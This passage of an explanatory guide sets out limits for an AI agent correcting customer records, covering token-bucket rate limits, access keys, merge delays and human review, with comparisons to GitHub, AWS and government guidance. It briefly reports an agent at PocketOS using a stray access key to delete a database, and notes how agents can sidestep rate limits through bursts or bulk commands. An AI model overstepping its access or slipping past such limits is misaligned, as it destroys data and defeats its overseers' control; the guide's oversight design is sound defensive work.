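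The law also gives the average number of mistakes in the database at any time. If the agent corrects five records a minute and gets 3% wrong, it adds 0.15 wrong records a minute. If each stays there for a working day of 480 minutes before the clerk finds it, the database will contain 0.15 × 480 = 72 wrong records. Finding them in half the time would halve that number, and so would halving the agent's speed.

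Little's law is about averages, so it can't detect a burst. An agent can average five records a minute while doing nothing all morning.

### Checks to run

A daily limit of 2,400 records averages five a minute, but it allows the agent to change all 2,400 in the last minute of the day. To find bursts, the employer should compare the agent's busiest ten seconds, minute and hour with the clerks' busiest periods of the same length. The comparison should include only actions that need a decision, because clerks' fastest moments may consist of scrolling or repeated key presses, as MaNa's did.

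If the software starts a new count at the beginning of each minute, an agent limited to five changes per minute can make five just before the minute ends and five just after, or ten in about two seconds. Counting the changes made in the most recent 60 seconds prevents this.

Accuracy needs testing at more than one speed. The employer could plant 200 records with known answers while the agent works slowly and another 200 while it works at its speed limit. That is just about enough to detect a rise in errors from 3% to 8%. If errors rise, the limit is too high, even if clerks work at the same rate. If they don't, the agent can do more with each action than a hurried clerk can, so a speed limit copied from hurried clerks restricts the agent less than it appears to.

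The most important test is to run the agent at all its limits together, on a copy of the database, while the clerk who will supervise it tries to follow and stop it. Testing one limit at a time won't show whether the clerk can cope with five changes a minute, ten open records and a full day of searches at once. If the clerk misses planted errors or takes too long to stop the agent, the employer should lower one or more of the limits and run the test again. Halving the number of open records, for example, may help the clerk more than halving the speed of changes.

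The clerks' records can show whether anyone has ever worked like this, but not how rare it is. An office with 20 clerks produces about 5,000 clerk-days a year. If none of them matches the agent's pattern, the true share of such days could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 5,000.

Finally, the employer should check whether a new limit has moved the agent's effort elsewhere. It should compare the week before the limit with the week after, using everything it can record about the agent's work, including things it doesn't limit, such as searches, emails, saved notes, calls to other programs and the size of each change. An agent limited to five database commands a minute may start sending commands that each alter 400 records. It could then alter 2,000 records a minute without breaking the limit, so the employer should limit the number of records altered instead.

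## Writing the limits for one agent: a worked example

The agent that corrects the 10,000 customer records needs limits that a database can enforce and a clerk can check. The employer should first write down what each limit protects, to see whether a figure based on human work would help in setting it.

| Limit | What it protects | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of changes | The clerk's time to decide hard cases and stop the agent | The clerk who supervises it |
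| Records open at once | Records from being left half changed | None, since it follows from the rate |
| Delay in stopping | Records the agent hasn't reached yet | None, since faster is better |
| Memory and access | Customers' privacy | A clerk reading one record at a time, without search |
| Wait before merging records | Customers, from mistakes nobody can undo | The office's working hours |
| Human approval | Customers, in cases no rule settles | An experienced clerk with a telephone, the customer database and the postcode list |

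The figures in this example are illustrative, and a real employer would measure its own:

- The agent runs for eight hours a day and refers 3% of records to the clerk. Half of these are possible merges.
- The clerk needs two minutes for each referred case and has two hours a day for them.
- An alarm for unusual changes calls the clerk, who stops the agent within ten minutes of the first error.
- The employer is willing to repair 50 records after a fault.

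### Start with the reviewer's time

Referring 3% of 10,000 records produces 300 cases, which take the clerk 600 minutes, or ten hours. In two hours a day the clerk can decide 60 cases, which sets the most records the agent should handle:

records per day = cases the clerk can decide per day / share referred = 60 / 0.03 = 2,000

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives similar advice for computers, telling engineers to test how many requests a service can handle and then turn away any above that number.

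A rate of 2,000 a day leaves no slack, though. Referrals arrive unevenly. If each record has the same 3% chance of referral, more than 60 referrals would arrive on almost half of all days. At three records a minute, the agent handles 1,440 a day and finishes the job in seven working days. It refers about 43 records a day, which take the clerk 86 minutes, and more than 60 would arrive on fewer than one day in a hundred.

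A faster agent produces a queue:

| Agent's rate | Referred on day 1 | Waiting after day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | Clerk finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a minute | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Day 7 |
| 10 a minute | 144 | 84 | 168 | 120 | Day 5 |
| 50 a second | 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 | Day 5 |

Going from ten records a minute to 50 a second doesn't finish the job any sooner, because the clerk still needs five days to decide 300 cases at 60 a day. An agent limited to 2,000 records a day would also finish on day five.

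The queue from a one-off job eventually clears, but the queue from a permanent job can keep growing. If the office received 4,800 new records a day and the agent kept up with them, the queue would grow by 84 cases a day. After 20 working days it would hold 1,680 cases, or 28 days of the clerk's work.

The clerk would probably start hurrying, because deciding 144 cases in two hours leaves 50 seconds for each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how software developers are adapting to AI-written code, warns that such pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review. That policy at least avoids pretending to review, but it would be a poor choice for merging customers' records.

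The employer can keep the queue from growing past 60 cases by making the agent pause whenever that many are waiting. If the 3% estimate is wrong and the agent refers 6%, it will pause often, and the employer will know to lower the rate or give the clerk more time.

### The token bucket

A token bucket is a common way to enforce an average rate while allowing short bursts. The employer sets a capacity *b* and a refill rate *r*, and the database follows three rules:

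1. Add *r* tokens a minute, but never let the bucket hold more than *b*.
2. Take one token for each record the agent changes.
3. If the bucket is empty, make the change wait for the next token.

An agent that begins with a full bucket can therefore make at most this many changes in *t* minutes:

*b* + *r* × *t*

The employer has already set *r* at three a minute. The clerk needs ten minutes to stop the agent, which could change up to *b* + 30 records in that time. This total must be no more than 50, so the capacity *b* can be at most 20. A capacity of 10 is safer, because the agent could then change at most 40 records in ten minutes, and the clerk would have 13 minutes to stop it before it could change more than 50.

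Suppose the agent has been idle, so the bucket is full. The agent then reaches a run of easy records that it can correct at one per second. The bucket gains one token every 20 seconds.

| Seconds | Tokens added | Records changed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 to 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has changed 13 records in a minute, although its nominal limit is three. It can't do so again until it has taken nothing from the bucket for 200 seconds. An employer that finds 13 too many can reduce the bucket's capacity, but the agent will then be slower to catch up after a delay.

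AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* gives the limits for a real service that runs customers' software. The bucket for looking up a cluster, or group of computers, holds 50 tokens and gains 20 a second. The bucket for creating, altering or deleting clusters holds 20 and gains one a second. These limits exist to keep the service fast and share it fairly, so they are little help in judging what a person could supervise. But separate buckets for reading and changing records would suit the office too, because reading a record can't damage it.

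The bucket should be in the database, where the agent can't alter it, and all copies of the agent should share it. If each copy had its own bucket, four copies could make 12 changes a minute.

### A ceiling on open records

If the agent spends 40 seconds on each record, then at three records a minute it has two open on average. A limit of four open records leaves some room for slow ones.

The database enforces the ceiling with four slots. A copy of the agent takes a slot when it opens a record and returns the slot when it closes the record. If no slot is free, the copy waits. In the minute above, the agent would run out of tokens after ten seconds, open four more records and then have to stop. If the clerk halted it at that point, only those four could be unfinished.

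The agent has to release a record's slot when it refers the record to the clerk, or four hard cases would block the agent until the clerk dealt with them. A slot should also expire after, say, five minutes, in case a copy of the agent crashes while holding it. The database should then cancel any unfinished change.

### Access and retention

At PocketOS, access mattered more than speed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider that held the database, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access key on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower keys, but its design made it easy to create one with more access than the work required.

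The agent in the office should get a key that lets it open one record at a time and change only the address fields, without being able to search by name. The database chooses which record comes next, so the agent can't collect several records from one family. The key should stop working when the job ends, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, recommends.

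Merges need an exception. When the points formula finds a likely duplicate, a fresh copy of the agent sees that pair and nothing else.

Each kind of information needs its own retention period. The software clears the agent's context window after each record. It deletes working notes about customers at the end of the next working day, once the clerk has checked a sample. General lessons can stay until the job ends, and the employer keeps its separate log of changes for 90 days.

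To enforce these periods, the software gives each new file an expiry date, and a scheduled program deletes expired files. The model's supplier may also keep copies, so the employer should ask the supplier what it stores and for how long.

### A wait before merging

When the agent at PocketOS asked Railway to delete the database, Railway's system did so immediately. The same request through Railway's website would have started a 48-hour wait. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since recovered the data and extended the wait to all deletions.

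Forty-eight hours is sensible for a company whose customers watch their systems all week. It's less suitable for an office that closes at weekends, because a wait that began on Friday evening would end before anyone came back. The office should count two working days instead.

1. The clerk approves the merge. The database marks it as pending and leaves both records unchanged.
2. The next morning, a second colleague receives a list of pending merges. Anyone in the office can cancel one.
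3. After two working days, the database checks that neither record has changed since the approval. If one has, the case goes back to the clerk.
4. Otherwise, the database merges the records and keeps copies of the originals for 90 days.

The wait has little downside, since a duplicate does hardly any harm in two days. But the wait is of little use if nobody reads the list.

### Cases that need a person

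The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs approval. In the office, the database can refer every possible merge, every change to a surname, every address missing from the postcode list and every record with a note attached. The agent may refer other cases when it is unsure, but it can't stop any of these from being referred.

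It is hard to keep the list short. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, suggests requiring approval for actions such as editing sensitive data. If that requirement covered every address, the clerk would spend 333 hours on approvals, twice as long as correcting the records by hand would take. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale.

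Its case study of Dayos, a software company, is more helpful. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The remaining 10%, including security changes, are off limits to the agent.

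The method would work for customer records, but not with the same proportions. Dealing with 40% of the records at two minutes each would take the clerk 133 hours.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* says that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one against requiring it for 3% of actions when the agent acts slowly enough for a person to review them.

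If the clerk is ill, referred records should stay as they are until someone else takes over. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action by default when no supervisor is available or no approval rule covers it.

IMDA also suggests watching how often people overrule the agent and how long they take. If the clerk rarely overrules the agent, the clerk may be approving everything, or the agent may usually be right. Planted cases can show which is true. In the office, the clerk decides before seeing the agent's view, so their agreement is better evidence that the agent is right than if the clerk had seen its view first.

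### The complete set

| Limit | Figure | How the office enforces it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3 records a minute, with a capacity of 10 | Token bucket | More than 40 changes in any ten minutes |
| Waiting cases | 60 | The agent pauses | Pauses on most days |
| Open records | 4 | Slots | Slots that often expire |
| Stopping | No changes after the clerk presses stop | The database refuses them | Any later change in the log |
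| Access | One record, or one pair | A key that expires with the job | Repeated requests for other records |
| Retention | Record: until closed. Notes: end of next working day. Log: 90 days | Expiry dates | Any file past its date |
| Merging | Two working days | Pending list | Nobody opens the list |
| Approval | Every listed case, at two minutes each | The database rejects changes without a decision | Planted errors get through, or decisions take seconds |

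Before using these limits on real records, the employer should run the agent at all of them together on a copy of the database.

### How GitHub separates its controls

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has a comparable system called agentic workflows. A project's owner can describe a job, such as sorting bug reports, in ordinary language, and an AI agent does it whenever a new report arrives. The system is still in public preview, and GitHub warns that it may change significantly.

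GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes most of the limits, and GitHub's *Deployments and environments* gives the options for review.

| What the control limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rate | 5 runs an hour per user in the example (the owner can choose 1 to 10) |
| Parallel work | One agent job at a time for each AI engine |
| Length of a run | 20 minutes by default |
| Agents assigning work to other agents | One assignment per run by default |
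| Delay | 10 seconds between assignments and 5 between starting other workflows, which nobody can switch off |
| Access | The agent can read but not write |
| Review | Up to six people or teams, one of whom must approve |
| Waiting period | Optional, from 1 minute to 30 days |

The limit on assignments prevents a chain reaction. If every agent could assign three more, the fifth round alone would add 243.

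The restriction on writing is probably the most useful to copy. The agent submits a request, and a separate program checks it and makes the change. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers wanted agents to have no access to passwords or keys. An agent built this way could not have used a forgotten key, as the agent at PocketOS did.

These controls show that separate limits are practical, but most of them protect computers. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* says the cap on runs stops a flood of reports from using up the computing budget. A run can also contain many changes. Five runs an hour, each correcting 100 customer records, would change more than eight records a minute, nearly three times the office's limit.

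Some defaults would also need changing. The cap on runs exempts anyone who can edit the project. That makes sense if the threat is a flood of requests from strangers, but it would exempt most of an employer's staff. Administrators can also bypass the review unless someone turns that option off.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) also separates its limits. Its sample policy allows at most 100 calls a minute and requires two approvals within 30 minutes for any deletion. That deadline suits a team that is always on duty, but if a clerk reviews cases for only two hours a day, most requests would expire before the clerk saw them.

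### Compared with a clerk and a script

The alternative is a single rule that the agent may work "no faster than a clerk with a script". The earlier script corrected 50 records a second, and the clerk then checked a sample of 100 records.

| | Single rule | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct the records | 3 min 20 s | 7 working days |
| Clerk's time | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Most records changed in the ten minutes after a fault | All 10,000 | 40 |
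| Records the agent can combine | Any it can open | One pair |
| Merges without a person's decision | About 150 | None |

The separate limits add ten hours to the clerk's work, all spent on referred cases. If a programmer needs three days to build them, the total is about 36 hours of work, compared with 167 by hand. But a small office with 1,000 records might do better to correct them by hand.

The protection is greatest for merges and privacy, where the single rule offers none. It is smaller for mistakes that set off no alarm. Suppose the agent misreads an abbreviation and gets 5% of records wrong. Under the single rule, 500 records are wrong before the clerk checks any. Under the separate limits, the agent adds 72 wrong records a day. A clerk who checks 15 records a day needs three days to have a 90% chance of seeing a wrong one, and by then 216 are wrong. Checking 45 on the first day gives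 the same chance with only 72 wrong, so the clerk should do much of the checking at the start.

The single rule is good enough for easy corrections that anyone can reverse. In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, Richardson (2026) argues that a coding agent's safe speed depends on which part of the software it is changing, and that teams should slow it down where they need to understand the result. The same applies to the records. If 4,000 of them only lack a space in the postcode, the clerk can fix them with an ordinary script in under two minutes.

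However, the rest of the job would still take seven days. The same 300 hard cases would now be among 6,000 records, so the agent would refer 5% of the records to the clerk. To keep sending the clerk about 43 cases a day, the employer would have to slow the agent to 864 records a day.
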